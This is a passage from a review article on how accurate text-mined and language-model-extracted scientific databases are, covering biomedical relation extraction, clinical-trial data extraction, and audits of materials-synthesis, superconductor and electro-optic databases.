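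Accuracy also depends on the type of document. *MEDAKA* (2025) extracted triples from drug leaflets, which state facts in short standard phrases, and human checkers found 96.6% of 3,549 triples correct. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) reports that 859 of 1,888 labelled triples from clinical guidelines were wrong. Guidelines contain a lot of advice that applies only to certain patients, and a triple has no field for the condition, so "Give drug X to patients with severe disease who cannot tolerate Y" becomes "X treats the disease". The same kind of context is lost when a database stores a conductivity without its temperature.

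### Negation, names and direction

Some errors are much more common in biomedicine than in materials science, such as storing a negative result as a positive one. Bachman and colleagues describe a sentence in which researchers reported that they had not found the protein MST2 adding a phosphate group to another protein, PPARγ. Three separate reading systems recorded that MST2 does add one. Systems can also record speculation as fact, turning "we tested whether A causes B" into "A causes B".

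SemRep has a rule for negation, so it stores a negated triple from a sentence in which a chemical "did not alter" cell growth. But the negating word has to come before the verb, with only adverbs or auxiliary verbs in between, and authors often put it elsewhere. Ming and colleagues left negated relations out of their model because they had only 30 examples, so a database extended with that model would gain no negative findings.

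Names are the largest single problem. "ER" can mean oestrogen receptor, endoplasmic reticulum or emergency room, and several reading systems always assign it the same meaning, whatever the context. TPP1 is the official name of one gene and an alias of another, ACD, and four systems matched it to the wrong one. Ordinary words can also match medical terms. SemRep's developers had to stop it from reading "best" as an inherited eye disease and "favor" as a brand of supplement. By 2020, they had blocked 706 such matches by hand.

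Even when the software identifies the right names and verb, it can connect them wrongly. It may swap subject and object, or record activation as inhibition. Chen, Goudey and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring automatic inconsistency detection for literature-based gene ontology annotation*, give the example of a sentence in which one worm protein, RHGF-2, acts on another, RHO-1. A careless human or machine reader can credit RHGF-2's activity to RHO-1. *GraphMERT* (2025) lists reversed relations as a typical fault in triples that a language model extracted from medical text, and overstated causes as a typical fault in triples from a smaller, specialised model.

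Extracting data accurately is harder from clinical records. A doctor's note may mention a parent's diabetes, a diagnosis that tests have ruled out, or a drug that the patient stopped taking years ago, and staff often copy old text into new notes. To fill in a variable such as "diabetes at admission", software has to determine whose condition it is, when it applied and whether anyone confirmed it. Notes also use local abbreviations, so a tool that works in one hospital may be less accurate in another. Researchers have run SemRep on clinical notes, but its scores above come from PubMed abstracts and don't show how accurate it is on those notes. Anyone building a dataset from patient records needs to measure accuracy on a sample of those records, separately for each variable.

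### Using repetition to estimate reliability

If a claim is true and important, many papers will probably repeat it. Bachman and colleagues used this idea in INDRA, a system that combines the output of several reading programs with human-curated databases. They ran six such programs on 567,507 publications, about two thirds of them as abstracts only. INDRA removed statements phrased as hypotheses, corrected commonly confused names, and merged statements with the same meaning. This left about 900,000 unique statements, each linked to its "mentions", the sentences or database entries that support it. "TP53 binds MDM2" had 2,494 mentions, but 63% of the statements had only one.

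Two of the researchers then checked 1,800 statements against the source sentences. The table shows how many were correct, by how often a given reader had extracted them:

| Reader | One mention | Two mentions | Ten mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 57 of 119 (48%) | 26 of 41 (63%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Sparser | 9 of 25 (36%) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| MedScan | 63 of 96 (66%) | 22 of 31 (71%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
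| TRIPS | 158 of 199 (79%) | 46 of 51 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| RLIMS-P | 87 of 109 (80%) | 24 of 26 (92%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |

An extraction is more likely to be correct when a machine reader finds it repeatedly, but for most readers precision levels off below 100%. Sparser, for example, extracted "MAOA binds MAOB" from ten different papers and was wrong all ten times. The papers described a statistical association between the two genes, and Sparser treated the word "association" as physical binding.

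INDRA's basic reliability model therefore separates random from systematic error. For a statement with n mentions from one reader,

P(wrong) = eₛ + (1 − eₛ)eᵣⁿ

where eₛ is the reader's rate of systematic error and eᵣ its rate of random error. Take eₛ = 0.15 and eᵣ = 0.4, round numbers that roughly resemble Reach. A statement with one mention is then wrong 49% of the time, with two mentions 29%, and with ten mentions 15%. Beyond that, further mentions make almost no difference.

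A second reader can lower the first term if it makes different mistakes. When only Reach had found a statement, precision rose between one mention and two but hardly rose after that. It kept rising with more mentions only when other readers had also found the statement. The basic model combines readers by multiplying their error probabilities, which assumes that their errors are independent. Bachman and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not fully independent, and the MST2 and TPP1 mistakes show why. Only 19% of the statements had support from more than one reader.

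The group also trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning classifier, on the checked statements and measured how well it ranked correct statements above wrong ones. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, on which a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one would score about 0.73, because 73% of the checked statements were correct. Mention counts alone gave 0.893. Adding information such as sentence length and support from curated databases raised the score to 0.942. Frequently mentioned statements made up a far larger share of the checked set than of the full collection, so these scores are useful for comparing the methods but not for estimating INDRA's overall accuracy.

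INDRA had about 127,000 statements that two human proteins bind, of which 26,000 were already in BioGRID, a human-curated database of protein interactions. From the reliability scores, Bachman and colleagues estimated that at least 28,600 of the others were also correct. That brings the total to at least 54,600 correct statements, or 43%, so anyone who downloaded all 127,000 could get more wrong interactions than right ones.

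The scores are useful for choosing among the statements missing from BioGRID. About 2,200 of them scored above 0.9, and the group expected about 1,870 of these, or 85%, to be correct. It expected 45% of the 41,600 that scored between 0.4 and 0.9 to be correct. A curator could check the highest-scoring statements first and stop when too few were correct to justify the effort. A model trained on the whole list has no protection from the errors unless its builders use the scores to filter or weight the data.

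Some users of SemMedDB have applied a cruder version of the same idea. For *SemaTyP*, an earlier drug-discovery model, researchers dropped every triple that SemRep had extracted only once, which cut 39.1 million triples to 17.7 million. The INDRA results suggest that this removes many random errors but few systematic ones. It also removes true findings reported in only one paper, and these are often new.

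Agreement between language models has been less informative so far. Xie and colleagues checked their triples against outside databases, which supported 37.7% of those from the best single model. Support was no higher for triples found by at least two of the four models (35.8%) or at least three (36.9%). It rose to 42.3% for triples found by all four, but these made up only 1,086 of 95,981 triples, and the uncertainty range overlaps with that of the best single model. These percentages understate correctness, since a true but new finding counts as unsupported.

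### Results of clinical trials

A systematic review collects all the trials on a medical question, and a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate. Someone has to copy the numbers out of each paper, and many groups have tested whether language models can do it.

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three models from 2024 on 36 trials about sepsis. For background items, such as the trial's design and the patients' ages, between 82% and 92% of the answers had no error. For outcomes, such as the number of deaths in each group, the share was 81% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 64% for GPT-4o and 28% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most errors were omissions, and the models rarely invented information. Scoring explains part of the gap between background and outcomes, because a background answer passed if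 it contained about 80% of the information, while an outcome had to be numerically right.

Newer models have not closed this gap. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on extracting 22 variables from each of 91 papers. Accuracy was around 90% for simple categories, 47–63% for items of medium difficulty, and 3–16% for those that needed clinical judgement or information from several sections. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 56.4%. The test required exact matches, and every model scored zero on one field because its answers and the reference used different formats. In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) scored models on complete sets of linked facts, in which the variables, method and effect size all had to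 be correct. The models almost never produced a correct set. They usually recognised the individual items but swapped their roles or attached numbers to the wrong analysis.

*MetaRigor* (2026) gives a plausible-looking example of such a mistake. SELECT2, a trial of a stroke treatment, reported deaths in hospital and deaths within 90 days. The reviewers wanted the 90-day figures, which were 68 of 177 patients with the treatment and 71 of 171 without it. One automated system entered the hospital figures instead, 42 of 178 and 44 of 174. All four numbers are in the trial's paper, so checking that each number appears in the source would not catch the error. The ratio of the two groups' death rates is about 0.93 either way. But the death rate in the treated group falls from 38% to 24%, which would distort any model's predictions of the risk of death if it were trained on these data.

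Taking numbers from the wrong trial arm distorts the comparison more. Swapping the two groups in SELECT2 turns a ratio of 0.93 into 1.08, so a treatment with slightly fewer deaths appears to have slightly more. The paper on *meta-pipe* (2026), another automated system, lists related errors: reading the wrong table, picking the wrong main outcome, and confusing results for all patients assigned to a treatment with results for those who completed it.

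Confusion between standard deviations and standard errors is harder to detect. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much patients differ from one another, and the standard error (SE) measures how uncertain their average is. For n patients, SE = SD/√n. Papers often print either one after a "±" sign. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, an SD of 10 and therefore an SE of 1. If the extractor records the 1 as an SD, the meta-analysis software divides by √100 again and gets an SE of 0.1. A simple meta-analysis weights each trial by 1/SE², so this trial gets 100 times its proper weight. Among ten otherwise identical trials, it would carry 100/109, or 92%, of the total weight.

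Headline accuracy figures in this field need a close look. One team reported that its tool, built on OpenAI's o3, extracted data with 100% accuracy. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, objected that the tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in fields such as theme, time and place, none of which required a numerical result.

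### How often people err

People are not very accurate at this work either. When one person extracts the data for a systematic review, error rates typically range from 15% to over 40%, according to a review cited in *Core open science practices in major medical journals*. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an error rate of about 30%, regardless of the extractor's experience, and pilot data in which numerical results had the most errors. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites error rates as high as 77% for outcomes.

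These rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. The 30% estimate included even small discrepancies from the reference. Another often-quoted finding is that 20 of 34 reviews by Cochrane, a leading producer of systematic reviews, contained errors. A small error rate per value can produce a result like this, because errors add up across a review just as they do across the fields of a record. With 45 extracted values per review and 2% of them wrong, about 60% of reviews would have at least one error.

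The usual safeguard is for two people to extract the data independently and settle their differences. A faster option is for one person to extract and a second to check. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a comparison of the two methods on 30 trials. Independent double extraction had the lower error rate, by 21.7%, but took 49 minutes longer on average. It is unclear whether the 21.7% is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. The researchers calculated six meta-analyses from both sets of data, and the combined results were nearly the same. This is reassuring for reviews, but it is little evidence about the effect of systematic errors in a large database.

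People often disagree because they interpret the criteria differently, not because they are careless. When two experts first judged triples for Xie and colleagues, they agreed on only 55% of them, because one was much stricter than the other. After the team wrote down explicit rules, agreement rose to 92% on the same triples and was 94% on 100 new ones. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* used two annotators per article, yet an audit still changed about a third of the "data sharing" labels it examined, mostly because the annotators had understood the definition differently. An ambiguous definition can therefore cause systematic errors in a human-curated database too.

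### Do machines now match people?

On some tasks, language models get 10–20% of fields wrong, which overlaps with the 15–40% error rate for single human extractors. This comparison is weak because the human figures come from older studies with different papers, fields and definitions of error. Most tests of language models also use human answers as the reference, which counts those answers as correct by definition. A fair test would score both against a third, more careful reading of the same papers.

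In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 fields from each of eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. Two medical students extracted the same fields independently, resolved their disagreements, and had a surgical resident check the result. Each model was fully correct on about 85% of the 384 fields. The researchers did not score the students' first attempts against the final version, which would have given a human error rate to compare with the models' on the same fields.

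The abstract states that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in the paper's table add up to 339 of 384, or 88.3%. The table also shows that the two models tended to err on the same fields. Leaving aside partly correct answers, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini on 21. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 25 × 21/384 = 1.4 fields, but both were wrong on 15, or 60% of the fields GPT-5.2 got wrong.

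This result means that a second model is a much weaker check than two independent error rates would suggest, although comparing the models would still flag an error when their wrong answers differ. It doesn't prove that the models share some fault of their own. Some fields are hard for everyone, and six of the 15 shared errors came from one paper. A mistake in the human reference would also make both models look wrong.

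Earlier models show a similar pattern. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that single models are about 80% accurate at extraction, and that when GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed, they were right 94% of the time. If two models each err independently on 20% of fields, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. Even if they gave the same wrong answer every time both were wrong, 94% of their agreed answers would be right. Independent models should do better than this, because wrong answers to an open question should rarely coincide by chance.

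Models also resemble one another more than experts do in some kinds of judgement. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' and experts' answers about papers on microbes and cancer. Overall, the models' long answers overlapped about as much as the experts' did, which is the basis for the title. But when asked for a study's limitations, the models tended to list the same ones, while the experts named different, complementary ones. Three experts would therefore notice more problems between them than three models would. However, the overlap scores, which another language model assigned, measure similarity rather than accuracy.

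Rule-based software makes the same mistake every time it processes the same wording, but language models vary more. When Oami and colleagues repeated their extractions at intervals of two to six weeks, only 45–66% of the outcome answers stayed the same across sessions. Some of the models' errors are therefore random, and repeated runs could reveal them.

There is less evidence about how often people repeat each other's mistakes, so nobody can yet quantify the difference. How the work is organised matters at least as much. Human curators usually divide the papers among several people, so one person's misunderstanding affects only that person's share. A database builder who runs one model with one prompt over 170,000 abstracts, as Kang and colleagues did, applies any misunderstanding to all of them.

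## Audits of released databases

In an audit, someone draws records from a finished database and checks them against the source papers, whereas the tests described so far start with papers and measure how well software reads them. An audit's result describes the data that a downstream model will learn from, after the builders' filters and clean-up steps. But it covers only precision, because a value that the pipeline missed has no record to check.

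### Recipes for inorganic materials

The synthesis recipes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory were checked by their builders in 2019 and by another group in 2025. Kononova, Huo and colleagues (2019), in *Text-mined dataset of inorganic materials synthesis recipes*, released 19,488 recipes for solid-state synthesis, in which chemists grind powders together and heat them until they react. Each recipe gives the target (the intended product), the precursors (the starting powders), the steps and their conditions, such as temperature and time, and a balanced chemical equation. A larger release in 2020 has 31,782 recipes, and several groups have trained models on the collection.

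The pipeline discarded any paragraph from which it could not build a balanced equation, and kept 15,144 of 53,538 paragraphs on solid-state synthesis (28%). When the team read 100 random paragraphs, 30 did not name all the starting materials and products, so a chemist could not have reconstructed the reaction either. The pipeline failed on another 42 because it had picked out too many or too few materials or could not parse a formula. It therefore recovered 28 of the 70 usable paragraphs in the sample, or 40%.

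The team drew 100 recipes at random and compared every field with the source paragraph. The target, precursors and equation were all correct in 93% of the recipes. The share fell to 64% when the sequence of operations also had to be correct, and to 51% when the conditions did too. All three figures are shares of whole recipes, although Sun and David later describe the 93% and 51% figures as F1 scores.

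Mixing caused much of the last drop. The software was right about only 62% of the mixing liquids it recorded, and it found only 55% of the mixing devices. Kononova and colleagues consider these details less important for many recipes, which is reasonable for predicting furnace temperatures but not for repeating a synthesis. Multiplying the precision of all nine fields gives an expected 27% of recipes with no errors. The actual share is nearly twice that, partly because many papers don't describe the mixing and perhaps partly because errors cluster in the same recipes.

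The 2020 release also has gaps that are not strictly errors. Sun and David found 1,090 recipes with no usable steps. About a quarter of formulas with a variable amount, such as the x in AₓB₁₋ₓC₂, have no value for it, so a model builder has to guess the composition or drop the recipe.

### The 2025 recheck

In *Solid-state synthesizability predictions using positive-unlabeled learning from human-curated literature data*, Chung, Walsh and Payne (2025) drew another 100 entries at random, this time from the 2020 release. They checked whether chemists had made the target by a solid-state reaction, whether the precursors were right, and whether the highest heating temperature was right. Only 63 entries passed all three checks.

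Twelve entries failed on the target. Seven had a wrong formula, in some cases the composition of the starting mixture instead of the product. Three described another kind of synthesis. The other two, for Nd₆Mo₁₀O₃₉ and LiBiO₃, recorded failed attempts. The pipeline missed these failures because it read only the abstract and the paragraph describing the procedure, while the papers report them in their results sections.

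Seven entries had wrong precursors, three of them because the software took the precursors from a different material or route in the same paragraph. Eleven entries lacked the hottest heating step, and another ten had the wrong temperature for it. In total, the 37 wrong entries contained 40 faults, so at most three had more than one.

The table compares the precision of the two checks with that of a dataset that Chung and colleagues compiled by hand:

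| Item | Recipes, 2019 check | Recipes, 2025 recheck | Human-curated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 97% | 88% | 99% |
| Precursors | 99% | 93% | 96% |
| Heating temperature | 85% | 85% | 98% |

The two checks of the recipes agree on temperature, which the 93% figure does not cover. They differ on targets partly because the 2019 team compared each entry with its paragraph, so an entry could pass even if the paper later reported that the synthesis had failed. Chance may also contribute, since a result of 63% from a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 53% and 72%.

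The human-curated set covers 4,103 oxides that contain two other elements. Chung read the papers alone over about a year, recording whether anyone had made each oxide by a solid-state reaction and under what conditions. A recheck of 100 positive entries found a precision of 96–100% and a recall of 89–100%, depending on the condition. Grinding and cooling were missed most often.

Negative labels were less reliable. A repeat search for 55 compositions that the dataset listed as made only by other methods found that about 14% of these labels were wrong. Ruling out a solid-state synthesis requires a thorough literature search, whereas a single paper is enough to prove that one exists. The same person did the curation and the recheck, so any misunderstanding of the criteria would probably have affected both.

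The group then used the curated data to look for bad entries in the text-mined recipes. Chemists usually consider the ingredients' melting points when choosing a heating temperature, so the ratio between the two stays within a fairly narrow range. Among 4,800 text-mined entries, 156 fell outside the middle 98% of the curated data on at least one version of this ratio. Only 23 of the 156, or 15%, had the right target, method and temperature. Widening the limits to the most extreme curated values left 52 outliers, of which 5 were right.

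Wrong temperatures were the most common fault. The paper prints their number as 23, but the stated share, 49% of 133 faulty entries, works out to about 65. All but six of the 156 outliers had temperatures too low for their ingredients, which suggests a systematic error. Chung and colleagues traced some cases to the labelled examples used to train the software. When a paper introduced a heating step with a general verb such as "prepare", the annotators had marked it as the start of a synthesis and not as heating. The software learned to do the same, so it could miss the temperature.

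The average temperature error in the random sample was 48 °C, and many solid-state reactions work over a much wider range. These errors may therefore matter less than the 63% suggests for a model that needs only a rough temperature. Wrong targets and precursors could do more harm, because models that predict temperatures use them as inputs.

The outlier check found only 133 faulty entries. If the 37% error rate in the random sample held for all 4,800 entries, nearly 1,800 would be faulty.

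Checking individual recipes also can't show what the collection lacks, so Sun and David compared it with lists of known compounds. It had recipes for 58% of the metal pairs known to form ternary oxides, 13% of those known to form sulphides and 6% of those known to form nitrides. They attribute the nitride gap largely to the pipeline using only papers published after 2000, since chemists did much of the work on nitrides earlier. Even if every recipe were correct, a model trained on them would have little basis for predicting how to make a nitride.

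### Predictions stored as measurements

A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below its transition temperature. In *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*, Lu (2026) ran an extraction model over about 26,000 papers and obtained 19,576 proposed records. Of these, 8,076 named something that is not a superconductor, an error Lu considers typical of a model reading a reference list. Filtering and merging left 3,137 records, each stored with the sentence meant to support it.

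Lu sampled 500 of the records in proportion to the database's mix of material families and temperatures. Lu then used two DeepSeek language models, neither of which had been used for the extraction, to check each record against the full text of its source paper. They checked whether the paper contained the value, whether the value belonged to the material in the record, and whether it was measured or calculated.

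One judge found both the value and the right material in the source for 467 records (93.4%), and the other did for 459 (91.8%). If the higher rate holds for the whole database, about 200 of its records lack support in their source.

Lu read the 33 records that the more lenient judge had rejected. One gives niobium a transition temperature of 0.55 K, which belongs to a junction, not the metal. Another lists CuH₂ at 40 K, although the paper gives only a lower limit, "Tc > 40 K". An entry of 6.5 K for iron selenide comes from a sentence about films that were not superconducting even at 6.5 K. In about half the cases, the number was in the paper, but the judge either classified it as describing another material or could not determine whether it did.

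The question about measurements showed that the database also presents some calculated transition temperatures as measured. Physicists publish both kinds, often in the same paragraph, and the database is meant to keep both and flag the calculated ones. Among the 500 records, the first judge found 38 calculated values, of which 23 had the flag and 15 did not. At that rate, the whole database would contain about 90 unflagged calculated values, in addition to the 185 flagged ones.

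In two of the 15 cases, the source sentence contained words suggesting measurement and others suggesting calculation, and the pipeline's rule gave measurement priority. Other cases came from tables of predicted structures, which had no such wording for the rule to use.

Computed values are much more common at high temperatures:

| Transition temperature | Share flagged as computed |
|---|---|
| All records | 5.9% |
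| 25 K and above | 9% |
| 50 K and above | 13% |
| 100 K and above | 21% |
| 150 K and above | 28% |
| 250 K and above | 41% |

The true shares are probably higher, since the flag misses some computed values. Most of the excess comes from hydrides, hydrogen-rich compounds that theorists have studied heavily. Above 100 K, the flag marks 57 of 158 hydride records but only 2 of 125 records for cuprates, a family of copper oxides. Four of the five records above 290 K are calculations. Someone who sorts the database to find the best superconductor will therefore see mostly predictions at the top, and a model trained without the flag would learn them as if they were experimental results.

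### What two model judges can establish

The two judge models agreed on whether to accept or reject 480 of the 500 records. They are good at comparing a record with its paper, and they found real faults in a set of records that would take a specialist weeks to check. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the accepted records are right, because both models come from the same company and used the same converted text as the extraction model. If the conversion had dropped a decimal point, all three would have received the same wrong number. In the test on knee surgery papers, models from different companies also tended to make errors in the same fields.

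Lu describes reading the rejected records and the computed ones by hand, but does not mention reading a sample of the records that the judges accepted. Such a check can find good records that a judge wrongly rejected, but it can't show how many faulty ones the judge accepted. If the first judge accepted a third of the faulty records and rejected no good ones, the true share of faulty records would be about 10% instead of 6.6%.

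A record can also match its source sentence and still be wrong. The highest cuprate entry in the database, at 175 K, comes from a theoretical scaling result that the pipeline stored as a transition temperature. The highest iron-based entry, at 109 K, is for a single layer of iron selenide on a substrate, but the database lists it under the bulk material, which becomes superconducting near 8 K. According to the paper, one of the pipeline's checks prevents this exact mistake, but the record is still in the database. The source sentence contains both the number and the name "FeSe", so a judge has to recognize that "FeSe" refers to the single layer in the sentence and to the bulk material in the record.

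The judges could not tell whether a paper's own measurement was right. All the cases Lu describes concern transition temperatures, so the 93% does not cover the database's other fields. In the column for the energy gap, another property of superconductors, Lu noticed a few values that belong to other quantities.

### Agreement with an older database

Comparing a new database with an existing one can check thousands of records at once with little effort. In *Machine-accelerated extraction of experimental superconducting parameters for physical insight and prediction*, Manium, Geisler and colleagues (2026) compared the transition temperatures in their database, AutoSuperCon, with those in SuperCon, a hand-collected database from Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS). AutoSuperCon holds eight properties of 6,793 superconductors, and most of its data come from more than 47,000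 preprints that they processed with GPT-5 mini.

For the 2,439 materials in both databases, R² was 0.96. The median difference was 0.25 K, or 3.5% in relative terms. R² is calculated as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences) / (total squared spread of the reference values)

so it depends on the range of temperatures as well as on the errors. Cuprates, with their high transition temperatures, make the range very wide. For the 2,014 materials at or below 30 K, R² was only 0.83, although the same software had extracted them.

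A few large errors can also lower R² while barely changing the median difference. If the reference temperatures have a standard deviation of 30 K, an R² of 0.96 corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of 30 × √0.04 = 6 K, which is 24 times the median difference. This pattern arises when most values agree closely and a few are badly wrong. Manium and colleagues traced the worst outliers to two kinds of mistake. The software had either mistaken a short-lived state created by light for the material's normal superconducting state or recorded a theoretical value as a measurement, the same fault as in Lu's database. They left these entries in because removing only the errors that the comparison revealed would bias the database.

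The comparison probably overstates the accuracy of AutoSuperCon as a whole. Only 36% of its materials are also in SuperCon, and these are likely to be the better-studied ones. When several papers report a material under the same conditions, AutoSuperCon stores the median, which limits the effect of one bad extraction. This does not help materials with a single report, which probably include many of the 4,354 missing from SuperCon. The researchers also removed the most implausible values by applying the same cleaning rules to both databases before comparing them.

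Comparison with SuperCon alone can't prove a value in the new database right or wrong, because SuperCon has known errors of its own and both databases could have taken the same wrong number from the same paper. Manium and colleagues also compared 24 critical magnetic fields, above which superconductivity starts to break down or disappears, with values from a 1976 survey. Of the two that stood out, one was an extraction error and the other reflected a real effect in strontium titanate, whose superconductivity depends on how many charge carriers the sample contains.

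### Electro-optic values from difficult papers

Manoj and colleagues audited values that had passed their pipeline's checks. In the latest run, the software extracted 816 candidate values from 43 papers. The checks accepted 414 of these values, held back 215 and rejected 187. The team compared the accepted values from three papers, on barium titanate, potassium niobate and lithium niobate, with a reference set that people had compiled from the same papers.

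These papers are hard to process. One is a scan, and all three list many closely related coefficients. A crystal's response depends on direction, so each coefficient has a label such as r₁₁₃ that identifies the directions involved. It also depends on whether the crystal is free to change shape or clamped in place. The 112 accepted values compared with the reference as follows:

| Result | Values |
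|---|---|
| Matches the reference in every field | 64 |
| Number differs by 2–5% | 4 |
| Right number, wrong direction label | 11 |
| Right number, clamped and free crystal confused | 2 |
| Wrong unit or power of ten | 4 |
| Coefficient absent from the reference | 17 |
| Number absent from the reference | 10 |

The wrong labels, conditions and units account for 17 certain errors. Another 13 values are wrong regardless of the reference. Some have labels that the crystal's symmetry forbids, and five are stiffness constants 100 times smaller than the values in the source text stored beside them. In total, 30 values are defective, or 27%. Another 18 don't match the reference but can't be shown to be wrong. If all 18 were errors, the rate would be 43%.

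Manoj and colleagues call this a stress test, not a random sample, and expect fewer defects in typical modern papers. That seems likely, but the three papers supplied 112 of the 414 accepted values, so 7% of the accepted data would be defective even if every other value were correct. The team also cites recent audits that found high error rates outside text mining, in databases of metal–organic frameworks (a class of porous crystals) whose structures were supposedly ready for computation.

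The 51% precision given earlier for this run comes from a separate gold standard of 303 values from 16 papers. The companion paper, *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (Datta, 2026), reports 48% recall on the same test. The audit's defect rate of 27% is much lower than the error rate this precision implies, but the audit used a more lenient standard. It counts a value as defective only when there is evidence that it is wrong, while the gold-standard test counts every value without a full match as wrong. By that stricter rule, the three difficult papers score 57%, close to the gold-standard result.

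Comparing values one at a time can also miss lost context. Manoj and colleagues found that 39% of 232 accepted electro-optic records had the same material, coefficient, source paper and recorded conditions as another record but a value more than 10% different. Every number may have been copied correctly, but the database lacks the condition that explains the difference, such as the crystal phase or an applied field. If a model uses only temperature and strain as conditions, 72% of the records conflict in this way. The model then receives different values for identical inputs and cannot learn when each applies.

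### Why audits and benchmark tests disagree

A database can be more accurate than the software that built it. Chung and colleagues report that the network that recognises precursors in the recipe pipeline had 89% precision and 91% recall in its own test. Among the recipes that yielded a balanced equation, both figures were 99%. A missing or wrong precursor usually prevents the equation from balancing, so most of these mistakes never reached the database. The 99% recall covers only recipes with balanced equations, so it is compatible with the loss of 60% of the usable paragraphs.

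The difference can also go the other way, because builders often leave difficult papers out of their tests. In *Text-mined dataset of solid-state syntheses with impurity phases using Large Language Model*, Lee, Cruse and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to build a successor to the recipe collection that contains 80,806 syntheses. They drew 78 papers at random for their test, then set aside 19 that were hard to annotate, for instance because the product's composition appeared only in a figure or table. Five more dropped out because GPT-4o returned nothing or badly formatted output.

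On the remaining 54 papers, targets had a precision of 90% and a recall of 69%. The five papers with failed output contained 15 of the 98 annotated reactions, and counting those as missed lowers recall to about 58%. The 19 hard papers are a problem for precision because the software can produce records from such papers during the full run, and the test does not measure how many of those records are correct. Papers with nothing to extract, which most benchmark tests leave out, pose the same problem.

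Within a single database, the error rate depends heavily on which records the auditors choose:

| Data | Sample | Share wrong or unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis recipes | 100 at random | 37% |
| Synthesis recipes | 156 with unusual temperatures | 85% |
| Human-curated negative labels | 55 at random | 14% |
| Human-curated negative labels | 24 that a model disputed | 46% |
| Superconductors | 362 with no known difficulty | 6% |
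| Superconductors | 138 with compounds known to cause trouble | 9% |

Chung and colleagues trained a model on their own data and checked 24 compounds that the model predicted could be made by solid-state synthesis but the dataset labeled as negative. Eleven of those labels were wrong. Searching for suspicious records finds errors efficiently, but the error rate among those records greatly overstates how common errors are in the whole dataset.

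Even a random sample can give different defect rates depending on whether the auditors draw papers or records. In the electro-optic run, 27% of the values from the three difficult papers were defective. Suppose that 5% of the values from the other 40 papers are defective. The defect rate would then be 6.5% averaged over papers but 11% averaged over accepted values, because the difficult papers contributed so many of them. A downstream model is trained on every record, so the rate in its training data would be 11% unless its builders give each paper equal weight.

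## Errors traced from a source into later databases and models

To show that an error has spread, researchers have to find it in the source, in the database, and in a study or model that used the database. An audit only counts the wrong records in the database. Researchers have partly traced a handful of errors this way, but at least one step in each case is still an inference.

### A conductivity 100 times too high

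The electrolyte value that Wang and colleagues found at 100 times its true size comes from a late-1990s paper that plots σT, the conductivity multiplied by the absolute temperature, with σ in siemens per metre. The builders of a later database misread the unit as siemens per centimetre.

The mistake is easy to make because of how researchers draw these plots. They usually take the logarithm of the Arrhenius relation, which turns it into a straight line against 1/T:

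ln(σT) = ln A − Eₐ/kT

Switching from S/cm to S/m multiplies every conductivity by 100, which adds ln 100 ≈ 4.61 to every point on the Arrhenius plot. The line moves up but keeps its slope, so the activation energy is correct whichever unit the reader assumes, and a unit error can't be detected from it or from the shape of the plot.

The garnet from the first section has a conductivity of 0.0012 S/cm at 298 K. On a plot of ln(σT), its point lies at −1.03 if σ is in S/cm and at 3.58 if σ is in S/m. If the axis is labelled only "ln(σT)", a reader who finds the point at 3.58 and assumes S/cm will calculate a conductivity of 0.12 S/cm. A specialist might doubt such a high value, but the same mistake would go unnoticed if it turned a poor electrolyte at 10⁻⁵ S/cm into a respectable one at 10⁻³ S/cm.

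Wang and colleagues traced the database entry by hand to the original article, so the link between the two is well documented. They also report that a machine-learning study used the database, but they name neither the database nor the study. They did not retrain the model with the corrected value, so it is unknown whether the error changed any prediction. Their discussion suggests that experts compiled the database, in which case people, not extraction software, misread the unit.

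The same group's screening of 83 papers on gel electrolytes gives some idea of how many papers could lead to such mistakes. Besides the nine papers in which text and figure disagreed, three had axes that could be read in more than one way, for a total of 12 (14%). Many of these problems may be minor. In the example where the text gives 25 °C and the graph shows nearly 30 °C, the conductivity would be wrong by only about 20% if the activation energy were 0.3 eV.

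Unit problems were more prominent in inorganic electrolytes. Wang and colleagues list 25 problems in 16 papers, and 13 of the problems concern units. They selected these papers because they had problems, so the list cannot give an error rate. Their database draws on 824 papers about inorganic electrolytes, but they do not say how many of those they checked in this way.

### Crystal structures damaged by cleaning

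Metal–organic frameworks (MOFs) are porous networks of metal atoms or clusters linked by organic molecules. Chemists have made too many to test each one for filtering carbon dioxide or storing hydrogen, so researchers simulate them. They take the structures from files that crystallographers deposit in the Cambridge Structural Database. The errors in this case come from those files and from the software that cleans them, which does not process the text of papers.

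The files need cleaning because a simulation needs one complete arrangement of atoms, while X-ray diffraction gives an average over time and over many copies of the crystal's repeating unit. A molecule that can sit in two positions therefore appears in both, overlapping itself. X-ray diffraction also barely detects hydrogen, and the pores often contain solvent. The best-known attempt to supply complete arrangements is the CoRE MOF database, whose builders released about 4,700 cleaned structures in 2014 and more than 14,000 in 2019.

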